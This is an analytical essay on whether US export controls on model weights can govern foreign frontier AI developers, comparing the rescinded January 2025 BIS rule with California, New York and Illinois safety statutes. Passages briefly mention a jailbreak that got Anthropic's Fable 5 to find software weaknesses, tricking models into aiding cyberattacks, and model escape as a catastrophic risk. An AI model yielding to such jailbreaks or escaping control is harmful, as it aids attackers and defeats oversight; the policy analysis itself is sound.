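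Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads all three statutes as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world. None of the statutes uses exactly that test, and a court might require more than a website that can be reached from within the state. But if the firm is roughly right, the statutes miss only developers who keep their models away from users in all three of these large states.

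### Four developers compared

Four hypothetical laboratories show where the two bodies of law overlap. Each has trained a model using 1.5 × 10^26 operations and has enough revenue to count as a large developer. The comparison assumes that all the statutes' duties are in force, that BIS had enforced the January 2025 rule, that the threshold in Note 2 was still below 10^26, and that the Nvidia chips are subject to the EAR. All except the one in Paris keep their weights private.

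| Developer | January 2025 rule | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London laboratory, Nvidia chips, sells in California | Covered, with easy terms among listed allies | Covered | Covered if the model is on offer or in use in New York | Covered if it has customers in Illinois |
| Emirati laboratory, Nvidia chips, no US customers | Covered, with a presumption of denial for many transfers | Probably out of reach | Not covered | No filing duty; other duties probably out of reach |
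| Chinese laboratory, Huawei chips | Not covered, unless the chips are subject to the EAR | Covered if it sells in California | Covered if the model is on offer or in use in New York | Covered if it has customers in Illinois |
| Paris laboratory, Nvidia chips, publishes its weights | Not covered after publication | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |

The London laboratory's chips bring its weights under the EAR, but the consequences are mild because the United Kingdom is a listed ally. SB 53 applies because the laboratory sells to Californians. It must publish its framework and transparency report, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The RAISE Act also applies if New Yorkers can use the model, and SB 315 applies if the laboratory has customers in Illinois. A company that sells online in California would have to make a deliberate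 effort to avoid the New York and Illinois laws. Safety law already covers this developer, so export law isn't needed to reach it.

The Emirati laboratory is the case that best supports using export law. The RAISE Act does not apply to the laboratory because its model is neither offered nor used in New York. The filing duty in SB 315 does not apply either. The wording of SB 53 and the rest of SB 315 does not exclude the laboratory, but it has no customers or offices in California or Illinois, so it probably has too little connection with either state for the courts there to act.

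The January 2025 rule would still have covered the Emirati laboratory's weights. Because the United Arab Emirates was not a listed ally, the laboratory would have needed a licence to copy the weights to its own servers in Egypt, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial. It would also have needed a licence to show the weights to an Indian engineer in Abu Dhabi. If it ran its data centre under BIS's approved status, it would have had to agree not to train a model of this size in the Emirates.

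The Chinese laboratory, by contrast, used no Nvidia chips, so the model-weights product rule does not cover its weights unless Huawei's chips are themselves subject to the EAR, as the United States contends for some of them. The state statutes do not depend on which chips a developer used. If the laboratory offers its model to New Yorkers, the RAISE Act applies, and customers in California or Illinois would bring it under those states' laws. If it serves only China, all three states' laws probably do not cover it, and export law may not either.

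The January 2025 rule covered the Paris laboratory's weights only until the laboratory published them. The state statutes make no exception for published weights, because making a model available for copying or modification counts as deploying it. Anyone in New York can download this model, and once someone there runs it, it is operating in the state even if the laboratory has never dealt with a New Yorker. The entry in the table is still "probably" because a court might decide that putting a file on a French website creates too weak a connection with an American state.

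Only the Emirati laboratory clearly fits the view, because the rule would have covered its weights and the state statutes probably don't cover the laboratory. State law reaches further than export law for the Paris laboratory, and for the Chinese one if it has American customers.

Export law also covered more of the models trained on another model's output. MultiState reported that the original RAISE Act covered "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, but that the final version leaves them out. The student model in the earlier example passed the 4E091 threshold only because its teacher's operations counted too. The state statutes count only the student's own training, which is a fifth of the threshold, so none of the three covers the model, even if its developer is in San Francisco.

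Export law probably reaches few developers that safety statutes miss, at least for now. Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 training operations, although analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As more models pass that threshold, it becomes more likely that some of their developers will do no business in the United States.

### Who argues for it

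Few writers make this argument in full, and most who come near it focus on chips and say little about weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest. It discusses "compute havens", places where developers could get computing power without the regulation they face elsewhere. A haven would need advanced chips, and the paper asks why the countries that make them would supply a place that undercuts their own security, regulation and competitiveness.

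Those countries are in a strong position to refuse. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on a single company, according to the paper, while each of the dual-use goods overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The paper also acknowledges that restricting chips encourages smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need less computing power. Large importers that lack effective rules for frontier AI, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent the limits.

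*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, ranks export controls on key semiconductor technologies as the furthest-reaching US means of influencing AI development abroad. Jurisdiction over American companies that operate foreign data centres may come second. But the influence of export controls depends on US dominance of key parts of the supply chain, and foreign buyers may switch to substitutes over time. The controls can also reduce American companies' revenue.

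*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) connects chips to safety more directly. It proposes international controls modelled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which member states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. National agencies would license exports according to the type and number of chips, the buyer and the intended use, in line with global safety standards. The paper favours export controls partly because they can prevent a dangerous accumulation of computing power, whereas most other tools apply to activity within a country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise proposes that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, but it supports export controls as a way to limit what rogue actors can do, a much narrower aim than making every foreign developer follow safety rules.

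Cremean (2026) argues that ECRA reaches overseas through the foreign direct product rule and through "catch-all" controls, which can apply to items that are not on the control list. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that ECRA and the EAR survived the rescission of the January 2025 rule, so the argument for export law's reach does not depend on the text BIS removed. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) called the United States one of the first countries to regulate AI through export controls, but this describes what BIS did and does not propose governing foreign training by controlling weights.

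A defender of the full position has to combine two arguments. The first is that developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, and they buy them from a very concentrated industry whose products mostly fall under US law already. The United States can use that control to claim jurisdiction over the models too, as section 734.9(l) did. The second is that the United States can threaten to cut off a developer's supply of chips, which might leave it unable to train its next model. That is a stronger threat than a fine of at most $1 million per violation in California, or $3 million for a repeat violation in New York, which a company with revenue above $500 million can afford.

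This is a reconstruction, and some parts of it are better supported than others. The works on compute give reasons to think that chips are a strong point of control, but the step from controlling chips to controlling the weights trained on them rests mainly on BIS's own reasoning in the January 2025 rule.

### Different laws for different purposes

If the Emirati laboratory had complied with the January 2025 rule by keeping its weights in Abu Dhabi and letting only Emirati engineers handle them, it would still have had no duty to publish a framework, report a safety incident or disclose its test results to anyone. Federal export law and state safety law serve different purposes, so extending export law to a developer that state law cannot reach does not by itself impose the missing safety duties.

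Export controls and safety statutes have different purposes. ECRA addresses other countries' military potential and US foreign policy. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls the chip controls the "toothier part" of American frontier AI regulation, but describes their aim as keeping the chips needed for massive training runs away from US adversaries, particularly China. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted "to create more transparency" and to let the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. It had any frontier developer in mind, including one in a friendly country with no hostile customers.

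The purposes of the export controls and the state statutes partly overlap. BIS was worried about chemical and biological weapons and about cyberattacks, and all three statutes include these in their definitions of catastrophic risk. The statutes also require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, though the January 2025 rule was stricter on this point for companies that received weights under licence exception AIA. But the statutes also count a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, and that could happen without any export.

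The state statutes let federal law replace one of their duties under certain conditions. California may designate a federal law whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, provided the law is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Developers can then follow that law instead of the state's reporting rules. New York has the same arrangement, and Illinois also requires the federal law to mandate comparable independent audits. The January 2025 rule would not have met these conditions in any of the three states because it did not require developers to report safety incidents. The yearly outside assessment under licence exception AIA covered the security of the data centre rather than the risks of the model.

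Defenders can reply that export law need not contain the safety duties itself. The United States could supply chips more freely to countries that impose such duties on their own developers, and restrict supply to compute havens. The January 2025 rule used a similar method for a different purpose. As Lowell, Rodriguez-Johnson and colleagues (2025) explain in *U.S. tightens controls on advanced computing chips and global AI diffusion*, it limited most countries' chip imports from 2025 through 2027 to 790 million units of processing performance each, a measure of the chips' combined power. BIS could raise a country's limit by up to 100 per cent if its government promised to protect the chips in line with US national security interests. The Emirates could have made that promise without passing any safety law. BIS could have reached the laboratory's safety practices only by asking the Emirati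 government for a different promise or by putting safety conditions in the laboratory's own licences.

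## The view that export law governs transfers and not safety

A second view holds that export law has a basic limit, because it governs who may receive a model and not whether the model is safe to build or run. A licence can include a safety condition only if someone has to apply for the licence. Under the January 2025 rule, nobody had to apply until controlled weights were moved or changed hands, or until someone from a third country gained access to them.

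Reddie (2026) comes close to this view in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Reddie writes that export controls regulate the transfer of goods, software and technical information across borders, but that the weights of leading American models stay in the United States and only access to their capabilities crosses the border.

### From training to publication

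The test case is the Emirati laboratory from the earlier comparison. It has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips and keeps the weights private. We also assume that its chips came without the training restrictions BIS attached to some chip exports.

The laboratory did not need a licence to train the model. Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) defined export, reexport, release and transfer more than eight years before the rule on weights, and none of its definitions covers computation inside a single data centre. Entry 4E091 did not apply until the model reached 10^26 operations, about two-thirds of the way through training. Before then, the laboratory could have copied the unfinished weights to its servers in Egypt without a licence under that entry, but afterwards it would have needed one.

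Passing the threshold would also have affected staff. An Indian engineer in Abu Dhabi would have had to stop handling the weights until a licence for the deemed reexport was granted, while an Emirati colleague could have continued, regardless of what either was doing with the model.

Using the finished model inside the company needed no licence either. The laboratory could have let it write software, plan experiments or work for days without supervision. BIS might have been able to regulate some internal use, because a change in end use also counts as an in-country transfer. A laboratory that moved its model from drug research to weapons design might have made a transfer without giving the model to anyone. BIS did not discuss this possibility in the preamble, and controlling changes in end use would not have helped against a model that was dangerous in its original use.

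The laboratory could also have sold access to the model over the internet, regardless of how capable the model was or how little the laboratory knew about its customers. BIS deliberately based the rule on where weights and large clusters were physically located, so that people everywhere could keep using advanced models through apps and APIs. It took the same approach with approved data-centre operators. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, they could offer API access and rent out chips for running models, and BIS would forbid this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. The June 2026 directive went further, and it is disputed whether remote access can be an export at all.

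The controls did not cover API access, which left a large part of the danger unaddressed. Reddie argues that the most strategically relevant risks of advanced AI come from using a model rather than possessing it. For example, someone can trick a model into helping with a cyberattack without having its weights.

Transferring a copy of the weights was the first commercial step that could require a licence, and whether it did depended on the recipient. The laboratory would have needed a licence to give the weights to an Emirati hospital across the street, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. Under licence exception AIA, it could have sent them to a French company in Egypt without applying, provided the company's facility met the security standards. The EAR also cover anyone who uses a password or other access information to release technology, even "to yourself",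 so an engineer who flew to Cairo and downloaded the weights there would have needed the same authorisation as the laboratory would have needed to send them.

Publication needed no licence. BIS ended its security guidelines for data centres by stating that nothing in them should be read to prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An operator that had to limit how fast data could leave its servers, to prevent theft of the weights, could still publish the same weights on a public website.

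### The publication gap

If a laboratory had found that its model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the rule would have allowed it to tell nobody and to keep using the model and selling access to it. If the laboratory had then published the weights, the control would no longer have applied to them.

BIS accepted this because it judged that the benefits of published weights exceeded the risks for the time being. Reddie adds the practical reason that nobody can contain weights once they have spread around the world.

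That practical reason supports leaving weights uncontrolled after publication, but it is a poor reason to leave the decision to publish entirely to the developer, because that decision is the last point at which anyone can stop the weights from spreading. BIS adopted a presumption of denial partly because it feared that a terrorist organisation might obtain a copy, and publication makes a copy available to any such organisation.

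BIS's judgement also depended on published models remaining less capable than closed ones. Any developer could have changed that by publishing a stronger model, and no later rule could have recalled the copies.

Commercial interest narrows this gap by discouraging some developers from publishing their weights. BIS observed that the weights can be the most valuable and closely guarded part of a model, and a company that depends on selling API access would lose much of its business by giving them away. A laboratory with other income or aims has more reason to publish, such as one that a government funds for prestige, or one whose parent company sells cloud services and wants more people running models on them. The rule did not stop such a developer from publishing. The state safety statutes at least require a developer that publishes its weights to produce a transparency report, although it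 does not need permission first.

### What an applicant had to show

A licence requirement puts the burden on the developer. Sending the weights without a required licence is a violation even if no harm follows, so the developer has to apply, supply the evidence and wait. BIS does not have to prove that the transfer would be harmful, and under a presumption of denial a weak application fails.

In the preamble, BIS said the government would weigh three things in applications for chips or weights: the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power or the performance of the model, and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. For weights in particular, it wanted to be sure that the recipient posed no risk of diversion and had adequate security. An application to send the laboratory's model to an Egyptian partner would therefore have dealt mostly with the partner, including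 who owned it, who could enter the server room, and how data could leave the building.

Performance was the only one of these factors that concerned the model itself, and BIS treated it as a reason for caution, since a more capable model does more damage in the wrong hands. The review policy for weights did not cover whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities or whether its safeguards worked. There is some logic to this, because a recipient who holds the weights can train the safeguards away, so their quality is a poor guide to what a thief could do.

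Unlike export law, an affirmative safety duty requires a developer to produce evidence that its model is safe enough before moving to the next stage, and a regulator can refuse to let it continue. Civil aviation has both safety and export controls. An American aircraft maker has to show the Federal Aviation Administration that a new design meets safety standards before airlines may carry passengers in it. To sell the aircraft to an airline in Iran, the company also needs an export licence. The government can refuse that licence even if the aircraft is safe, and granting it is no evidence that the design meets safety standards.

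| | Export licence for weights under the January 2025 rule | Affirmative safety duty |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer needs permission | Before a controlled transfer or release | Before a set stage, such as a larger training run, internal use or public release |
| What the developer has to show | The recipient is trustworthy and will keep the weights secure | The model's risks are acceptably low |
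| What happens after a refusal | The developer keeps the weights and can go on using them | The developer has to stop, fix the model or abandon it |
| What happens after approval | The licence generally lasts four years | New evidence or changes to the model can reopen the decision |
| Publication of the weights | No permission needed | The developer has to make its case first |

Export control and safety regulation differ most in what happens after a refusal. If BIS had refused the Egyptian transfer because it thought the model extremely dangerous, the model would have kept running in Abu Dhabi and remained available through the API. A safety regulator that reached the same conclusion could have ordered the laboratory to shut it down.

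BIS shortened the usual licence term for advanced chips to one year but left the term for model weights at the standard four. People can discover new ways around a model's safeguards within weeks of its release, so evidence of safety may be out of date long before a licence for weights expires.

None of the three state statutes imposes an affirmative safety duty in this full sense, because none requires a developer to convince a regulator before it trains or releases a model. The statutes do apply to risks that arise inside the company, which the January 2025 rule did not address. BIS knew about such risks, since its preamble quoted an October 2024 presidential memorandum warning that harm could occur "even without malicious intent if AI systems and processes lack sufficient protections". Even so, it aimed the rule's controls almost entirely at theft and diversion.

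### The reply: licences can carry conditions

Defenders of export law can answer that licences are more flexible than this comparison suggests. One reason BIS gave for requiring licences worldwide was that it could then impose conditions that reduce risk. If BIS can require a recipient to hire guards, it may also be able to require a developer to test its model.

The January 2025 rule contains a detailed set of conditions to build on. These are the storage standards for weights received under licence exception AIA, in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748. Besides the window ban, the limits on outbound data and the exclusion of some staff, the paragraphs, which AGORA reproduces, contain these requirements:

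- Paragraph 14 covers the building and its computers. The operator had to put advanced weights, and secret methods for training them, in the highest federal security category for confidentiality, integrity and availability. It also needed ways to detect tampering, procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and an analysis of possible attackers, weak points, the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do.
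- Paragraph 15 covers software and networks. The operator had to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely, keep logs of how people used the system, including any tools for fine-tuning, and protect its API against attempts to extract the model.
- Paragraph 18 covers people. The operator had to check staff with unescorted access against US sanctions lists and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights or help others misuse them.

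These conditions are demanding, but almost all of them are meant to keep the wrong people away from the weights. In its public answers about the rule, BIS summarised the requirements for data centres as covering ownership, chips and data, cybersecurity, supply chains and personnel, and mentioned no tests of what a model might do. An operator could have met the requirements of all three paragraphs while storing a model that nobody had tested for whether it could help with biological weapons.

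The conditions of the exception also applied to the recipient's copy. If the Japanese company in Osaka sent its weights to a French partner in Kenya, the partner's facility had to meet the standards, but the company's own data centre did not unless it had BIS's approved status or had itself received the weights under the exception. A thief could have targeted the original instead of the well-guarded copy in Kenya.

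### From security to safety evidence

Tests of dangerous capabilities would have been the easiest addition. BIS already considered a model's performance in licence decisions and planned to use technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy to compare models. The analysis in paragraph 14 includes the consequences of a successful attack, which an operator can hardly estimate without knowing what the stolen model could do. BIS could reasonably have told the Emirati laboratory to test its model for biological and cyber capabilities and submit the results before sending a copy to Egypt. This would have been a modest extension of the existing conditions, because the purpose would still have been to judge the damage from diversion.

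Evidence about safeguards is harder to fit into export control, because whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards. It is more relevant when the recipient plans to offer the model to its own customers. BIS could then require the recipient to keep the safeguards in place, watch for misuse and report failures. Its terms for operators with approved status provided a precedent. They made operators responsible for ensuring that nobody used items subject to the EAR for arbitrary surveillance or other human rights abuses. Operators also had to keep records for five years and open them to BIS, and they could lose their status if they broke the terms. BIS had therefore already placed conditions on use as well as on storage, though it had not asked for proof that a model was safe.

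The Commerce Department went further in June 2026. Reddie reports that it imposed controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after officials learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that might help people carry out cyberattacks. About two weeks later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the licence requirement for certain trusted partners' access to Mythos 5, on the ground that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. By then Anthropic had made commitments of its own. The episode is good evidence that officials are willing to link export permission to a model's safeguards, but weaker evidence about foreign developers, because Anthropic is an American company with foreign staff and customers and badly needed the permission.

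A laboratory that keeps its model at home needs no such permission. BIS could have made its approval of the Egyptian copy depend on how the laboratory ran the original in Abu Dhabi, for example by requiring it to test the model before using it internally. But the laboratory could have avoided the condition by dropping the Egyptian plan. A condition aimed only at accidents in Abu Dhabi would also be harder to connect with ECRA's military and foreign-policy purposes than one aimed at theft.

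Such conditions therefore work best on developers that want to share closed weights with a few chosen partners. They have much less effect on a developer that keeps its weights in-house, and they could make publication more attractive to one willing to give them away. If BIS had demanded six months of safety testing before the laboratory could send its weights to one company in Egypt, the laboratory could still have posted them online the same day.

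## The view that the rule cost more than it protected, and its withdrawal

The companies that sell AI chips, by contrast, thought the January 2025 rule controlled far too much, and that the United States would lose customers and goodwill for little gain in security. Their objections were nearly all about chips rather than model weights, but when the Trump administration withdrew the rule, it dropped the control on weights along with the chip quotas.

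### The tiers and the quotas

The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement by different amounts for different countries. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the three groups of countries, commonly called tiers. Tier 1 was 18 allied countries. Tier 3 was Macau and the D:5 countries, where the existing restrictions stayed. Tier 2 was every other country, including India, Brazil, Poland and Israel.

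Each Tier 2 country had a quota of 790 million units of processing performance. Once its buyers had used that up, BIS would review further applications under a presumption of denial. BIS calculates a chip's processing performance by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 16,000 units, so the quota equals about 49,000 such chips.

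That is a lot of computing power for one developer but not much for a large country. At 40 per cent efficiency, 49,000 of these chips would reach 10^26 operations in about two months, so the quota alone would not have stopped a Tier 2 country from training a model covered by 4E091. To prevent that, BIS relied on other parts of the rule, mainly the training bans it attached to some chip exports.

### The chip industry's case

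The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) sent BIS its comments on 15 April 2025. Its members account for more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry's revenue, so they must include Nvidia. Comments were due by 15 May, the day companies also had to start complying. The association filed early to give the new administration time to change course.

The association complained that the Biden administration had written the rule in its last days without formally consulting the industry. It also rejected BIS's description of the rule as addressing "only the starkest risks" at the frontier of AI. The licence requirement applied regardless of the buyer's intended use or the number of chips. According to the association, it even covered consumer products and older chips already used in gaming, education and agriculture.

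BIS had included a licence exception for small buyers, which let a company outside Tier 3 receive up to 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 of the chips described above. The association replied that a fixed limit would soon be out of date, because some of its members' products had become nearly four times as powerful in two years. If that happened again, the same limit would cover only about 420 chips. The exception also excluded sales through distributors, even when the manufacturer knew who the final customer was.

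The quotas drew the most detailed criticism. India and Luxembourg had the same quota despite their difference in size. One large cloud company could use up a country's whole quota before its competitors got any, so every supplier had a reason to apply early and ask for more than it needed. A replacement for a broken chip could also count against the quota as a new chip.

The association also argued that BIS would count some chips more than once. An unfinished chip may cross several borders as different companies make, cut, package and test it, and each crossing could use up part of a quota. In the association's example, chips with a real capacity of 0.9 million units add up to 2.7 million across the countries they pass through. A country with a big packaging industry could exhaust its quota without gaining any data centres. BIS had created a separate exception for chip manufacturing, but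 the exception did not cover repair and refurbishment.

The association also made a broader argument about competition: if American chips became hard to buy, foreign customers would turn to other suppliers, even less advanced ones, and come to see the United States as unreliable. It cited press reports that Alibaba was promoting its cloud services abroad and that Huawei had opened a data centre in Egypt. These reports show that Chinese companies wanted the business, but not that the rule was driving customers to them, since one dates from May 2024 and the other from the week after the rule's publication. Because BIS never enforced the rule, there is no record of how buyers would have responded.

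### Countries in the second tier

Foreign governments objected too. AP News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to complaints from the technology industry and other countries, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from US partners and allies.

The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that the rule put more than twenty NATO allies in Tier 2. The correct number is 19, which is still more than half of the alliance's 32 members. The list also split the European Union, with ten member states in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2. A German company could buy advanced chips on easy terms while its Polish competitor had to share a national quota. The association suggested that BIS use the country groups already in the EAR, which reflect years of judgements about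 which governments are reliable.

The Trump administration took up this complaint. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, called the previous administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". He still wanted to share the technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, which was close to the Biden administration's stated aim.

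### The Biden administration's defence

BIS had presented the rule as a way to export American AI safely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the stated aim was a "trusted technology ecosystem" from which adversaries could not obtain advanced AI. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) adds that buyers and countries that accepted safety and security conditions would get the best American models and the large clusters needed to train them.

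On this view, a Tier 2 quota was a starting point for negotiation. A government could have it doubled by making security commitments, and a data-centre operator could apply for approved status. The association replied that only a few very large cloud companies would benefit from that status. Biden officials also said they had consulted the incoming Trump team, according to news reports cited by Lowell and colleagues.

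Later events support BIS's worry about chips reaching China through third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly because Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could rent them there. In November 2026 BIS required licences for advanced chips going to those four countries and Brazil, all of which had been in Tier 2, because of the risk of diversion.

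The Trump administration thus came to share part of its predecessor's diagnosis, although it singled out a few countries and did not ration chips for most of the world. Its replacement is stricter in some respects. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the computing power that a data centre may provide to restricted-country companies before suppliers need a licence is now less than half what the old small-buyer exception allowed.

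### Hardly a word about weights

The Semiconductor Industry Association's comments cover quotas, country groups, manufacturing, repairs and record-keeping, but don't mention model weights. Its members sell chips, and their customers own the weights. The department's announcement of May 2025 doesn't mention weights either.

Some observers had expected the weights control to outlast the quotas. DLA Piper (2025), writing four days after President Trump took office, suggested that keeping the inner workings of frontier models from foreign adversaries "may be a rare area of common ground" between the two administrations. That prediction was wrong about the rule, but it looks better in light of the Trump administration's June 2026 directive.

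The industry's argument about competition could also have been made against the weights control. A company in Warsaw that bought Nvidia chips would have accepted a US claim over any closed model it trained on them with 10^26 operations or more, whereas chips outside US jurisdiction came without that claim. Few buyers would ever train on that scale, but a chip maker would least want to lose those few because they would order tens of thousands of chips.

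The complaint about second-tier status was stronger for weights than for chips. A Polish company could receive chips until Poland's quota ran out, but if it applied to receive weights controlled under 4E091, even from a German partner, it faced a presumption of denial from the start. Large cloud customers and Tier 2 governments therefore had grounds to object.

The weights control, however, would have imposed little everyday burden. The Warsaw company would have needed a licence only to move its weights or share them with certain people, and most developers of closed models try to avoid that anyway. This makes the control harder to condemn as burdensome than the chip quotas, which would have affected every large buyer in well over a hundred countries.

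### What happened in May 2025

The rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, although many accounts state that it ceased to be law in May 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department had rescinded it, as did AP News. In November 2026, the National Law Review still dated the rescission to 2025.

The department "announced a rescission" in a press release on 13 May 2025 and said that BIS planned to publish a regulation to formalise it. It also said that Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. An agency removes a regulation by publishing another one, so the press release did not itself remove the rule.

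Several law firms noticed the distinction at the time. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) referred to an "intent to rescind". Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) treated the announced rescission and the decision not to enforce as separate acts. Kirkland & Ellis wrote that the department had "initiated" a rescission, as did Akin in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), despite the title. Akin later noted that BIS had issued an updated press release.

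The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 (JD Supra, 2025), although companies did not have to comply until 15 May. 4E091 and section 734.9(l) had therefore been part of the EAR for four months when BIS announced, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind them.

| Date | Event | Position of the weights control |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The rule becomes effective | In the EAR, but companies don't yet have to comply |
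| 15 January 2025 | The Federal Register publishes the rule | Same |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announces the rescission and the instruction not to enforce | Still in the EAR |
| 15 May 2025 | The main compliance date passes | Licences required on paper, but not in practice |
| 15 January 2026 | The compliance date for the storage standards passes | Same, now with the storage standards |
| March 2026 | Commerce refuses to return to the rule | Same |
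| 12 June 2026 | Commerce requires licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter | Same |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the replacement rule for public inspection | Same |
| 19 November 2026 | The replacement rule takes effect | Removed |

According to Holland & Knight, on the last of these dates BIS removed entry 4E091, section 734.9(l), licence exception AIA, the small-buyer exception and the approved status for data centres. Morrison Foerster accurately says that BIS removed "most of" the January 2025 rule, because BIS kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide scope of the product rule for chips.

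### Eighteen months on paper

Suppose that in July 2026 the Japanese company from the earlier example had sent its closed weights from Osaka to a customer in Brazil. Without a licence, the company would have broken US law as written. But BIS officials had orders not to act on such violations, and the company would have been very unlikely to apply for a licence.

Kirkland & Ellis explain that General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, store, use or service an item while knowing that someone has violated the regulations in dealing with it. In principle, a Brazilian customer that knew its copy of the model had been supplied in violation of the regulations could also have committed a violation by running it.

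How much this mattered to a company depended on how far it trusted the instruction not to enforce the rule. Kessler had addressed the instruction to his own officials, and a later under secretary could have reversed it. The release contained no promise of immunity for transfers made in the meantime. Removing a regulation does not ordinarily cancel liability for violations committed while it was in force, although BIS would have found it awkward to punish companies for relying on its own public announcement.

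Companies had some reason for caution, because BIS reinterpreted a different rule after the fact. In November 2026 it stated that its October 2023 controls had always covered some sales of chips to data centres in third countries that mainly served Chinese companies. Many companies had assumed otherwise, and BIS told those in violation to disclose their violations voluntarily. It made no similar statement about the January 2025 rule.

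For a year and a half, chip exporters were in effect complying with a superseded version of the regulations. Kirkland & Ellis told clients in May 2025 that the restrictions from before the January 2025 rule remained in effect, which was a fair guide to what BIS would enforce. But by then the regulations contained the worldwide licence requirement, and Morrison Foerster describe the November 2026 rule as restoring the earlier requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. They add that it was unclear whether parts of the January 2025 rule that only wrote down earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

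When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models in its June 2026 directive, the EAR still contained 4E091 and its worldwide licence requirement. The department acted by letter instead, and BIS later said it had never enforced the January 2025 rule, which implies that it did not regard the letter as an application of 4E091.

### Why the weights control went

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives no reason specific to weights in its summary of the November 2026 rule. It describes the removal as formalising the rescission announced in May 2025, and the reasons given then were innovation, paperwork and diplomacy. The accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions neither weights nor the rule that BIS was rescinding.

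BIS could have kept the weights control while dropping the quotas. The worldwide product rule for chips survived, so BIS could still have traced its jurisdiction from an etching machine in Taiwan to a model trained in Osaka. The objections to quotas and tiers explain why BIS wanted to replace the framework as a whole, but not why it gave up its claim over foreign-trained weights.

One possible explanation is that the administration preferred to control what goes into a model. In the new rule, BIS set out to keep companies based in D:5 countries from using American chips to train advanced models, wherever the chips were. The Semiconductor Industry Association had observed in April 2025 that companies could use AI computing power without possessing a chip, in ways that chip makers could not control. But controlling who may rent chips does not stop an allied developer from handing over a finished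 model, the problem BIS had written section 734.9(l) to address.

The removal affected American and foreign developers differently. Weights stored in San Francisco no longer have their own control-list entry, but they are still subject to the EAR, as is everything in the United States. For weights trained in Osaka, section 734.9(l) had usually been the only link to US law. A Japanese company's chips remain subject to the EAR, but the company can now send a model trained on them to Brazil without a licence.

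## Whether the statute allows control of models and of access to them

BIS has removed its control on weights from the regulations, but Congress has not changed ECRA, so a later administration could try to restore the control. Anyone who wants export law to reach foreign developers has to show that the statute covers weights and, if a developer keeps its weights at home and sells access over the internet, that letting a foreigner use a model is an export. The view that export law governs only transfers depends on such use not being an export.

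The Commerce Department took a position on both questions in June 2026, the only time so far it has used export law against a frontier model. No court ruled on whether the department's position was correct.

### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. Their report reached the government.

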